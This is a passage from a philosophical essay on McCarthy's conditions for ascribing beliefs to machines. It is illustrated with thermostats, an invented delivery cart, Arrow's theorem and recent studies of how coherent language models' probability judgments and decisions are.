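Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. If we take its answers literally, a model that answers "Madrid" both times believes both that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that it isn't.

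But we can explain the answers better by ascribing to the models one firm belief about Madrid and a poor grasp of an unusual question. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of several of the open models and found that the word "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens another likely answer of the same kind, such as Paris. When the model is very confident of the original answer, the weakening often isn't enough to change it. The more confident models were of an answer, the more likely they were to repeat it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were undecided.

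Other tests ask for probabilities. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) gave three small models pairs of claims, exactly one of which had to be true. For example, one claim might be that a token is red and the other that it is blue, when those are the only two colours. The probabilities a model gives to the two claims should add up to 1. All three models failed, and their totals were off by two to ten times as much as their answers changed when the researchers paraphrased a claim. In a simulated network of agents, Qwen3-4B's paired probabilities added up to 1.18 on average. These models have only three or four billion parameters, and larger ones do better on familiar rules. In *OptimismBench* (2026), when tested in English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone, although Mistral Large did so in 10%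 of cases.

Some of a model's incoherence may also come from how we measure its probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that for Qwen3.8-27B, the probabilities of a statement and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.293 when read from the model's first token, but by only 0.122 when the model stated them in words. Hofweber and colleagues' definition is closer to the first-token method.

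Whether the questions come in one chat or several makes an even bigger difference. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would score 95% or higher on a review site. They tested three rules: equivalent events should get the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, and a narrower event should never get a higher probability than a broader one. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

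Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern with stock returns. They asked 15 models about 14 related events, one per session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. When GPT-OSS-120B had to give all 14 probabilities in one answer, its incoherence almost disappeared. 95% of its answers were the same each time they asked, so randomness wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made it less coherent.

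These results look like fragmentation, with each chat as a fragment, and here we know the triggers in advance. If we treat each chat as a separate machine, as suggested earlier, two chats can disagree without either machine being inconsistent. But these chats differ only in the question, so a precise probability that came from the weights should show up in all of them. If it doesn't, we should ascribe something vaguer to the weights, such as the belief that the event is unlikely. The results within a single chat are good, but a model that has just given an event a probability of 0.6 can work out that the opposite should get 0.4. This shows that it knows and applies the rule, which is what McCarthy most wanted of analytic beliefs, but not that it had two matching degrees of belief before anyone asked.

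The strongest recent models are fairly coherent even across separate calls. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) + P(¬Z) × P(X | ¬Z)

For example, X might be that a news report is true, and Z that its source is careful. A model reads the source's track record and gives each of these probabilities in a separate call, so that it can't adjust one to fit another. Potash compared the direct answer for X with the one calculated from the parts. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from inconsistency that persists across wordings. The gaps are measured in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

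| Model | Average gap | Persistent part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The second column gives more weight to large gaps and uses fewer questions, so it can exceed the first. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around a consistent value as the wording changes, while Gemini's inconsistency persists when the questions are reworded. We therefore have much reason to ascribe inconsistent beliefs only to Gemini. The estimates are rough, and for Opus the persistent part of the inconsistency could be as high as 0.14.

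All seven models did well on invented problems that stated every number, with average gaps of at most 0.055. They had the most trouble when they had to turn verbal evidence into probabilities and combine several linked claims, where the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Passing such tests wouldn't show that a model's beliefs are coherent as a whole. Dies and colleagues note about their own test that every pair of beliefs can be coherent when the full set isn't, as was the case with Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street.

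Inconsistency can also help a user find some of a model's less reliable answers without knowing the right ones. In every model Potash tested, the direct answer tended to be further from the truth on questions with larger gaps. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

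## Why prefer to ascribe fewer beliefs?

A belief set can be consistent and still contain many more beliefs than we have reason to ascribe to the machine. Suppose we say that a thermostat believes Wellington won the battle of Waterloo. This doesn't contradict its belief that the room is too cold, and it has no obvious consequences for the heating. If we say that the thermostat has always believed it, it doesn't violate the condition on change either. We need the economy condition to rule it out.

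In the 1979 text, McCarthy gave this condition four parts:

- We should ascribe as few beliefs as we can while still accounting for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.
- With the same proviso, the beliefs should change as little as possible from one state to another.
- If one belief predicate ascribes only part of what another does, and accounts for just as much, we should prefer the smaller one.
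- A predicate that applies to a family of machines is better than one that applies to a single machine.

The third part, the subset rule, is the only one that he put into symbols. We should prefer *B1* to *B2* if

∀*s*,*p*: *B1(s,p)* ⊃ *B2(s,p)*, but not conversely,

and *B1* accounts for all the outputs and state changes that *B2* does. So whatever *B1* ascribes in any state, *B2* ascribes too, and in at least one state *B2* ascribes something more.

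McCarthy's drafts of April and 3 December 1976 have only the first two parts of the condition. He added the rest later. By early 1977 he was using the idea behind the subset rule to answer colleagues who had asked why his definition didn't let them ascribe beliefs to stones.

### Stones and the battle of Waterloo

The smallest belief predicate, the empty one, ascribes no beliefs in any state, so every other predicate contains it. A stone that never changes or acts has no state changes or outputs to explain. The empty predicate therefore explains as much about the stone as any other, and the subset rule selects it.

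The thermostat does something, so the empty predicate leaves its behaviour unexplained. McCarthy's three sentences about the room, together with the goal that the room should be OK, explain all of it. Adding the sentence about Waterloo makes the predicate larger but explains nothing more, so under the rule we leave it out. We also leave out a belief about whether the heat is on. At 19 degrees the thermostat sends the same message to the furnace whether the heat is on or off, so this belief would not help explain the thermostat's behaviour.

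We still ascribe the goal to the thermostat even though, like the sentence about Waterloo, it never changes. Without the goal, the belief that the room is too cold doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heat. We can tell whether a belief is idle by taking it away and seeing whether we can still explain as much, not by checking whether it changes.

The preference for less change bears on whether to use McCarthy's three sentences or a richer predicate that includes beliefs about the actual and desired temperature, a choice he left open. Suppose a cold room warms from 15 to 18 degrees. On the simple predicate, the thermostat believes throughout that the room is too cold. On the richer one, its beliefs change three times, counting in whole degrees, even though it keeps the heat on the whole time. Economy is a reason to prefer the simple predicate until we need to explain a wrong reading.

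### Three ways to measure economy

McCarthy's "fewer" could mean at least three things, and they don't always agree.

The subset rule is safe, but it often can't rank two belief sets because it compares them only by inclusion. Suppose a booking program refuses to sell a seat. One observer ascribes two beliefs to it, *a*, "the flight is full", and *b*, "nobody should sell seats on a full flight". Another ascribes only *c*, "this customer may not buy tickets". Neither set contains the other, so the rule can't rank them. The same would be true if the first set had a thousand beliefs, none of them *c*.

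Counting sentences gives an answer for any two finite sets, and here it favours {*c*}. But the first observer can write "*a* and *b*" as one sentence, which makes the count equal. She can even join all the beliefs of any machine into one sentence and report a single belief. Forbidding the word "and" would not solve the problem, because an observer can also replace "he is a man" and "he is unmarried" with the single sentence "he is a bachelor". Like the measures of inconsistency, the count partly depends on how the observer writes the beliefs down.

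A third method is to measure how long a description we need, in bits. This also lets us weigh the cost of ascribing beliefs against what they explain:

total length = length of the belief predicate + length of whatever behaviour it leaves unexplained

Suppose a thermostat sends one of three messages every minute for a day, and we have a record of the room's temperature. Writing down all 1,440 messages takes about 2,280 bits, at 1.58 bits each. If we can state the belief predicate in 125 characters of 8 bits, we need only 1,000 bits to work out every message from the temperature, which saves 1,280 bits. Adding the belief "Wellington won the battle of Waterloo" takes another 296 bits and saves nothing. For the stone there is no record to shorten, so ascribing any belief to it adds bits without saving any. Daniel Dennett later used a similar comparison in "Real Patterns".

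The length of a description depends on the code we write it in. By a well-known theorem, the shortest descriptions of a machine in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, which is the same for every machine. But that constant can easily be thousands of bits, which is more than the whole description of a thermostat, so we have to agree on a code before we compare small machines.

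A set of beliefs can also have a shorter description than one of its subsets. For example, a booking program may have 10,000 facts in its database, 37 of which never affect anything it does. The rule "It believes whatever is in the database" is very short, but leaving out the 37 idle facts would make it longer, because we would have to list them.

| Candidates | Inclusion | Number of sentences | Length of description |
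|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} or {*a*, *b*} | {*a*} | {*a*} | {*a*} |
| {*a*, *b*} or {*c*} | No answer | {*c*} | Depends on how long *c* is |
| {*a*, *b*} or {*a* ∧ *b*} | No answer | {*a* ∧ *b*} | Nearly a tie |
| All 10,000 facts, or all but the 37 idle ones | All but the 37 | All but the 37 | All 10,000 |

The table assumes that both candidates account for the behaviour equally well. In the last row, most people would choose by length. We would say that the program believes what is in its database, including the 37 beliefs no customer has ever asked about. The subset rule is best for rejecting beliefs that have nothing to do with how a machine works, like the one about Waterloo. Leaving out a belief that a general rule already covers makes the ascription smaller but not simpler.

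Similarly, McCarthy prefers predicates that fit a whole family of machines. A single predicate for all thermostats saves us from writing a new one for every design, though this preference doesn't concern how many beliefs each machine has.

### Circumscription

McCarthy also used minimisation in circumscription, a method he published in 1980 for drawing conclusions by assuming that a property applies to as few things as the known facts allow. Suppose a program is told that flights 12, 30 and 41 are cancelled. These facts don't rule out that flight 50 is cancelled too. If the program circumscribes "cancelled", it assumes that no other flights are cancelled, and it drops this conclusion if it is later told that flight 50 is.

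A property *P* is minimal in this sense if it satisfies the known facts *A*, and nothing strictly smaller does:

*A(P)*, and there is no *P′* such that *A(P′)* and *P′* ⊂ *P*

If we let *P* be a belief predicate and *A* the requirement that it account for everything the machine does, the result is very close to the subset rule. In both cases, minimising by inclusion can leave more than one minimum. If a program has only the information that flight 12 or flight 30 is cancelled, there are two minimal possibilities, and it can conclude that exactly one flight is cancelled but not which. Similarly, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*} may both be minimal ascriptions. McCarthy's rule for individual beliefs doesn't choose between them either, since under it a machine believes only what all the reasonably good predicates ascribe to it.

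Circumscription is stricter than the subset rule. It allows only candidates that satisfy all the facts, while the subset rule requires only that the smaller predicate account for as much as the larger one, even if neither accounts for everything. McCarthy needed the weaker requirement because he thought that mental descriptions of people always leave some behaviour unexplained, so no predicate would qualify if it had to account for everything. His statement of the economy condition doesn't mention circumscription, although he was developing both in the late 1970s.

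### Why not ascribe no beliefs at all?

We can predict everything a thermostat will do from its circuit diagram, so we can explain all its behaviour without ascribing any beliefs to it. The empty predicate, which ascribes no beliefs, is smaller than McCarthy's, so why doesn't a preference for fewer beliefs favour it? The same argument would remove the beliefs of any program whose code we have, and perhaps those of people, if physics determines what they do.

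One reply is that a belief predicate accounts for a machine's behaviour by showing that the machine does what it would do if it had those beliefs and goals. The empty predicate doesn't show this. The circuit diagram provides the whole explanation, so we shouldn't credit the empty predicate with it. The subset rule compares belief predicates with one another, and McCarthy's is a better belief predicate than the empty one.

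This lets the thermostat keep its beliefs, but it also makes it harder to deny beliefs to stones. McCarthy's rule denies beliefs to stones that don't change and don't behave, but real stones roll down hills. We could ascribe to a rolling stone the goal of being as low as possible and the belief that the valley is to its left. This explains why it rolls left, which the empty predicate doesn't do. If we object that gravity already explains the rolling, we are allowing physical explanations again, so we must also allow the circuit diagram to explain the thermostat.

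So the subset rule can't settle the matter alone. We also need a reason to describe something in terms of belief. McCarthy thought that an ascription should carry information, and wrote that it has to distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would be in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. The belief "The room is too cold" meets this requirement. It distinguishes a thermostat at 18 degrees from the same thermostat at 22, and if someone puts a candle under it, we can say that it wrongly believes the room is too hot. The stone's supposed belief adds nothing to what we know from the slope. It also stops explaining the stone's behavior once the stone gets stuck in a hollow, where we would have to invent a new belief to explain why it stays there with the valley just over the ridge.

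McCarthy (1986) told Dennett in a letter that things which arose neither by design nor by natural selection almost never have a non-trivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. Complexity isn't what matters, because, as he pointed out in the 1979 paper, a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to it. He thought the same was perhaps true of a computer's basic hardware without its program.

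McCarthy's other reasons concern what observers can do with a complete description. One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid on which every cell is 0 or 1. At each step, a cell at 0 becomes 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are 1, and a cell at 1 stays 1 if two or three neighbours are. John Conway, who invented the game, and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of cells can act as computers that copy themselves. McCarthy imagined robots built from such patterns. They know the laws of their world and its exact starting state, so they have the equivalent of a circuit diagram for everything, including one another.

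A complete description of their world doesn't help robots predict what their neighbours will do. Any simulation they run is slower than the world, so it never catches up with the present. No cleverer method can work for every pattern, because a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others and assume that they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. He admitted that he had no idea how to prove this. The argument shows that a complete description can be useless for prediction, but not that beliefs are the only shortcut. It also doesn't apply to a thermostat, whose circuit diagram anyone with some training can follow.

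For thermostats, McCarthy relied on the constancy of the three beliefs across different designs. Each design needs its own diagram, whether it uses a metal strip that bends as it warms or an electronic sensor. Suppose a diagram takes *C* bits, the shared belief predicate takes *b* bits, and for each design it takes *t* bits to say which internal states go with which beliefs. For *k* designs we then compare

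*kC* bits for the diagrams with *b* + *kt* bits for the beliefs

If *C* is 1,200, *b* is 1,000 and *t* is 400, the diagram is shorter for one thermostat design, at 1,200 bits against 1,400. For two designs, the description in terms of beliefs is shorter, at 1,800 bits against 2,400, and the difference grows with each further design. The diagrams contain more information, such as how far the strip bends, but few people need it.

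This is a good argument against using the diagrams, but a weaker one for using beliefs. The rule "It turns the heat on a degree below the setting and off a degree above" also fits every thermostat and is at least as short, so an engineer can get all the constancy McCarthy wanted without mentioning belief. McCarthy partly allowed for this when he wrote that describing a machine may require mental qualities "or qualities isomorphic to them". Unlike the engineer's rule, the belief predicate groups thermostats with many other things, including chess programs, booking systems and people. They all do what they believe will achieve their goals, and can all go wrong because of a false belief.

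For a single thermostat, then, ascribing beliefs is at best as economical as using the engineer's rule, so someone who prefers the rule isn't making a mistake. The case for ascribing beliefs is stronger for machines so complicated that no short rule connects their inputs with their outputs. The few beliefs we ascribe to such a machine may be the only compact description available, though we would need experiments to find out whether they predict anything.

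### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single degree of belief can predict what a language model will say and do when it is given the same question in many forms.

They used three subjects, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, weight and blood pressure history. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about the two conditions of a social science experiment and judged which would have the higher average result.

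For each case, the model gave 16 separate answers. Three were reports of how likely it thought the thing was, as a number, on a verbal scale and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, for example whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 combined four levels of caution with three ways of describing them. The model might have to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, or decide whether to take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test. All three come to the same thing for someone who simply wants the best average result. If the ratio is *r*, the probability at which one should act is

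*t* = 1 ÷ (*r* + 1)

so a ratio of 4 gives 20%. The other ratios were 2, 9 and 19, which give 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that behind all 16 answers there is one number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, the model's degree of belief. It relates to each decision *j* by

logit Pr(the model says yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*), where logit(*z*) = ln(*z* ÷ (1 − *z*)) and β*ⱼ* > 0

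The more strongly the model believes the patient is ill, the more likely it is to answer yes. Each decision has a threshold at which yes and no are equally likely, and β*ⱼ* determines how sharply the model switches between them there. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If β*ⱼ* is 4, the model answers yes about 90% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 4% of the time when *z* is 0.1. If β*ⱼ* is 1, it answers yes 63% and 31% of the time, so the belief is much less useful for predicting the answer. The average reported probability is *z*, which ties *z* to the ordinary scale of probabilities.

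These restrictions matter because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single real number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. Ascribing one belief is therefore economical only if the step from the belief to the behaviour is also simple. Their model also has about forty fitted numbers for each combination of language model and subject, so it isn't quite as sparse as it sounds. But these numbers stay the same for all 500 cases, and only *z* varies.

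They fitted these numbers on some of the cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred *z* from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by the share of pairs of cases they put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5, and by *R²*, the share of the variation in the answers that they explain.

The nine language models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable, the first score was between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R²* was between 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower. They were only somewhat more likely to say yes when *z* was higher, while the strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite threshold.

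A stricter test used the same α and β for all 12 cautious decisions and considered only how far *z* was from the threshold in the instructions. Smolin and Wilder fitted this version on two of the three ways of describing the decision and predicted the third. They did the same with the three subjects, and with both at once. For the strongest models, the predictions were almost always in the right order, and *R²* was about 0.6 to 0.8. For the weaker ones, they were much less accurate than before. An observer therefore needs to learn how a weak model decides separately for each kind of task, but can apply what she knows about a strong model to a new subject.

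The three descriptions also affected the weaker models differently, and many of them needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet. The strongest model largely lacked such effects, and its thresholds were also closest to the ones in its instructions. This makes it harder to dismiss *z* as a vague score for how ill a patient looks. Such a score would predict which patients a model screens first, but the model would have no particular reason to switch near 0.2 when the instructions imply 20%.

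### Would a second number help?

Smolin and Wilder tested whether the models had some further attitude that varied from case to case, such as unusual caution about certain patients. They gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, for all nine models in all three subjects, and the predictions were nearly identical to those made with one. Allowing a more flexible relationship between *z* and the answers didn't help either.

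This is very close to the comparison in McCarthy's subset rule. The version with two numbers can do whatever the version with one can, by ignoring the second. Since the two-number version explains no more of the behaviour, we should prefer the one-number version. But all 16 answers were about the same yes-or-no question, where one number is most likely to be enough. A chatbot that has to treat a patient, reassure her and plan her next appointment would need many more beliefs.

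For the best models, the probability a model stated when asked captured over 90% of the predictive value (measured above chance) of a belief inferred from all its other answers, so we hardly need the 16 answers. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions contained information about the right answer that *z* had missed, which would mean the model was acting on something that the ascribed belief leaves out. For the highly capable models, the amount of missed information was small, below 5% on a scale relative to how common the condition was.

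### Whose belief is it?

The models wrote new reasoning for each of these answers, and that reasoning varies between attempts, so Smolin and Wilder asked how much of a belief comes from the weights and how much from the reasoning. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases in each subject. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about the probability, without having to give a number. It then continued each piece five times, ending each time with a probability, which made 750 answers per model and subject.

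Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike. The reasoning the model started with typically accounted for about half of the variation between answers about the same case. In a larger version, the model wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave all 16 answers after each. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict an answer fairly well from answers that followed different reasoning, but they generally did better, sometimes much better, with answers that followed the same reasoning.

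The weights therefore supply a rough belief about each case, which the reasoning then adjusts. Someone who wants the simplest description of the model as a whole can ascribe the rough belief and accept larger errors. To predict what the model will do in a particular conversation, she has to ascribe a more specific belief to the combination of the model and the text it has written so far. The extra detail meets McCarthy's standard because it explains behaviour that the rough belief does not.

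Every task in the experiments was a single decision about one unknown fact, so the results don't show whether a few beliefs can predict a long series of actions. Smolin and Wilder also dropped cases where a model didn't give all 16 answers in a usable form, which left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. And they compared one hidden belief with richer versions of the same idea, not with a formula that goes straight from a patient's record to the model's decision. For kidney disease, where the record has about a dozen entries, such a formula might predict quite well without mentioning belief, much like the engineer's rule for the thermostat. It is harder to imagine one for the transcript of a Werewolf game.

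## What happens when the criteria conflict?

A description of a machine's beliefs that does better on one of McCarthy's conditions can do worse on another. For example, the shortest list of beliefs may leave out obvious consequences, and the most consistent list may not explain what the machine does.

McCarthy didn't say how to choose when the criteria conflict. He worded two of the four conditions as requirements: a belief set "contains" obvious consequences and "changes in a reasonable way". The other two are preferences, for consistent beliefs over inconsistent ones and for economical ascriptions over wasteful ones. We might therefore put the requirements first and use the preferences only to choose among ascriptions that meet them. But the requirements are loose, because the consequences only have to be "sufficiently" obvious and the beliefs only have to avoid changing "too rapidly".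 The only priority McCarthy set is that economy mustn't come at the expense of accounting for what the machine does, and he put no such limit on the preference for consistency.

### A cart and a locked door

Here is an invented example. A delivery cart carries parcels around a large building, and its memory contains three sentences:

- Door 3 is locked.
- All east doors are unlocked.
- Door 3 is an east door.

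The first came from a sensor this morning, and the other two came from the building manager last year. When the cart has a parcel for a room behind door 3, it takes a longer route that avoids the door. But if someone asks whether door 3 is unlocked, the cart answers yes, because the routine that answers questions looks for a general rule first and finds the one about east doors.

We could describe the cart's beliefs in at least four ways:

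| Name | Beliefs ascribed |
|---|---|
| Stored list | The three sentences in memory |
| Full list | Those three and "Door 3 is unlocked" |
| Short list | "Door 3 is locked" and "Door 3 is an east door" |
| Split list | The four sentences of the full list in two fragments: "Door 3 is locked" guides the route, and the other three guide the answers |

"Door 3 is unlocked" follows in one easy step from the manager's rule and the fact that door 3 is an east door. If the cart also answers yes about doors 5 and 9, that is good evidence that it takes such steps. The full and split lists include this consequence, but the stored list doesn't. The short list leaves out the manager's rule, so the consequence doesn't follow from that list.

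Including consequences makes an ascription less economical. If the building has 40 east doors, one stored rule produces 40 further beliefs, most of which will never affect a delivery. If the manager then withdraws the rule, we have to say that the cart loses 41 beliefs instead of one. The easy consequences may also be endless. If door 3 is locked, then it isn't false that door 3 is locked, and it isn't false that it isn't false, and so on. We can't measure the economy of an infinite belief set by counting, because adding a belief about the battle of Waterloo doesn't increase the number of beliefs, although the subset rule still excludes it.

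Now suppose the manager withdraws the rule. The cart still avoids door 3, but when someone asks whether the door is unlocked, it now answers no. By the measure of change used earlier, the stored list changes by a third, since it loses one of its three sentences, and the full list changes by half. The short list is the most stable because it doesn't change at all, but only because it leaves out the belief that the message affected. As a result, nothing in it could explain the cart's response to the new evidence.

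The short list is also the only one without a contradiction. The three sentences of the stored list can't all be true, though any two of them can. The full list contains a second contradiction, between "locked" and "unlocked". Each fragment of the split list is consistent, but the two fragments contradict each other.

However, the short list can't explain why the cart originally answers yes, unless we say that the cart is lying or broken. With the full list, we can explain everything the cart does by some belief, but only after the fact, because the same four beliefs would also explain a cart that drove up to door 3 and told everyone it was locked. The split list lets us predict both the route and the answer. The cart's program gives us an independent reason for the split, since it uses different routines to choose routes and answer questions.

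### Does the cart believe what it says?

Everything in the stored list is also in the full list, so under the subset rule we should prefer the stored list if it accounts for as much of the cart's behaviour. It may seem to, because it contains both premises the cart uses to get its answer.

But McCarthy also wanted a machine's assertions to be among its beliefs, unless we have reason to ascribe a goal that involves lying. The cart asserts that door 3 is unlocked, which isn't in the stored list. To keep that list, we would have to ascribe to the cart a goal of deceiving people about doors. We have no evidence for such a goal, and adding it would make the stored list as long as the full one. The subset rule would then favour neither list, since it can only recommend the smaller of two sets, and the condition on assertions would break the tie.

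We could also say that the cart believes door 3 is unlocked only while it is answering the question, and that the rest of the time it believes just the three stored sentences. This ascribes less than the full list does and accounts for the same behaviour, so we should prefer it under the subset rule. But the cart then gains and loses a belief every time someone asks about the door, and under McCarthy's economy condition we should also prefer beliefs that change less, so two parts of the same condition can conflict.

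One reason to give a machine's assertions this much weight comes from a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942. It is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual explanation, which is that a person who asserts something represents herself as believing it. If the cart's "yes" is an assertion, anyone who denies that the cart believes the door is unlocked must say that the cart misrepresents itself.

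The cart's "yes" may not be an assertion, though. Moore's sentence stops being absurd if the speaker is only reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. The cart may be doing something similar with the manager's rule. Philosophers also disagree about whether we should assert only what we believe or only what we have good grounds for. On the second view, the cart's answer shows only that it has grounds for saying the door is unlocked, and the stored list already contains those grounds.

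Zheng and colleagues tested whether 12 language models understand sentences like Moore's. The models mostly rated such a sentence as making less sense than an ordinary one but more than a flat contradiction, as people do. When the speaker, Robin, was reading from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentence more often, by 53 percentage points on average if they reasoned in writing and 40 if they didn't. Nearly all of them answered that if Robin's evidence pointed one way and her belief the other, she might well say what she believed.

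But the models didn't apply this consistently. When they were asked what situation Robin might be in when she uttered Moore's sentence, they often accepted situations in which, by their own account, she would not have said it. Some of them named Moore in most of their written reasoning. They seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, without working out what a speaker must believe. All the questions were about Robin, so the results don't show whether a model's own statements express its beliefs, and philosophers still debate whether a chatbot can assert anything. Matching beliefs to assertions is therefore a weaker tie-breaker for a chatbot than for a person, especially when the chatbot may be reciting something.

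### Three ways to combine the conditions

To compare methods of choosing, we can give each list an invented score on each criterion, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst). For behaviour, we treat the cart's "yes" as an assertion, and for change, we give more stable lists higher scores. The split list scores lowest on economy because we also have to describe how it is split.

| | Consequences | Change | Consistency | Economy | Behaviour | Total |
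|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Full list | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Short list | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Split list | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

One method is to rank the conditions strictly, choose by the most important one, and use the next only to break ties. If consequences come first, we choose the full list when economy is second and the split list when consistency is second. If economy comes first, we choose the short list without needing a tie-break.

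In a weighted sum, a good score on one criterion can offset a bad score on another. If all the weights are equal, the short and split lists tie at 9. Doubling the weight of behaviour puts the split list ahead by 12 to 9, and doubling the weight of economy puts the short list ahead by the same margin. No weights can make the stored list the sole winner, because any weight on behaviour large enough to put it ahead of the short list also puts the full list ahead of the stored one.

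The most cautious method is to prefer one list to another only if it is better on every criterion. Hardly anyone would object to this, but it settles none of the six comparisons between these lists. It doesn't rule out even the stored list, because each of the other lists does worse on at least one criterion.

McCarthy's one stated priority rules out choosing the short list for its economy, because the list doesn't account for the cart's answer. But we could still choose it for its consistency, and McCarthy didn't say how much unexplained behaviour we should accept to avoid a contradiction.

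### Could there be a general rule?

A similar problem arises in choosing between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Accuracy resembles accounting for a machine's behaviour, and simplicity resembles economy. Kuhn argued that each quality is imprecise and that they often conflict. Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the rough features of planetary motion, but calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work with either. Copernicus's theory also conflicted with the accepted physics of the time, whose explanations of falling stones and water pumps assumed that the earth stood still.

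Kuhn concluded that two scientists can agree on all five qualities but weigh them differently, and so choose different theories without either being irrational. He thought there were many acceptable rules for choosing a theory and no neutral way to choose among them.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that the situation may be worse, because there may be no acceptable rule at all. He treated each quality as a voter who ranks the theories, and applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved about elections. In our case the voters are McCarthy's conditions and the candidates are the four lists. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into one overall ranking, and it has four assumptions:

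- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the rule.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets her way.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four requirements if there are three or more candidates. A strict ranking of the criteria fails the last requirement, because whichever criterion comes first overrides the others. Okasha considered whether scientists could accept this and always put fit with the data first. He objected that data contain errors, and a theory that fits them perfectly fits the errors too. We would have the same problem if we always put behaviour first when ascribing beliefs. If the cart swerved once because of a loose wheel, we would have to say it believed in an obstacle that wasn't there.

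Arrow's first assumption is doubtful here. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, pointed out that how simple a theory is doesn't depend on the data, so simplicity can rank a given set of theories in only one way. For seven theories and two criteria, Arrow's assumption covers more than two billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 could occur in a small model Morreau built. Belief sets are similar. The stored list has three sentences and one contradiction whatever a cart does, and only its scores on the other criteria can vary between carts.

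In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepted this criticism but replied that the threat remained, because versions of Arrow's theorem hold with far fewer combinations. Nobody had yet shown whether any of these versions applies when one criterion is fixed and another is free to vary.

Morreau himself proved a related result, about neutral rules, that matters more for McCarthy. A neutral rule treats any two pairs of candidates alike if the conditions rank them in the same way. If the conditions rank different sets of candidates in enough different ways, a neutral rule based only on rankings must let one condition override the rest. McCarthy wanted his definition to cover any machine, and thermostats, carts and chatbots may well provide the variety the proof needs. But Morreau saw nothing unscientific in giving up neutrality, since the relative importance of fit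 and simplicity may differ between ecology and physics.

Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. If the short list scored 4 on economy instead of 3, every ranking in the table would stay the same, but the short list would have the highest equally weighted sum. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Okasha showed that Arrow's conclusion no longer holds if we can compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another. Measuring each criterion more precisely isn't enough without such a comparison. We can compare percentage changes, as long as no score is negative. For example, the full list has 33% more sentences than the stored list but accounts for both of the cart's behaviours instead of one, a 100% gain. The description length discussed earlier goes further, because it measures economy and behaviour in the same unit, bits.

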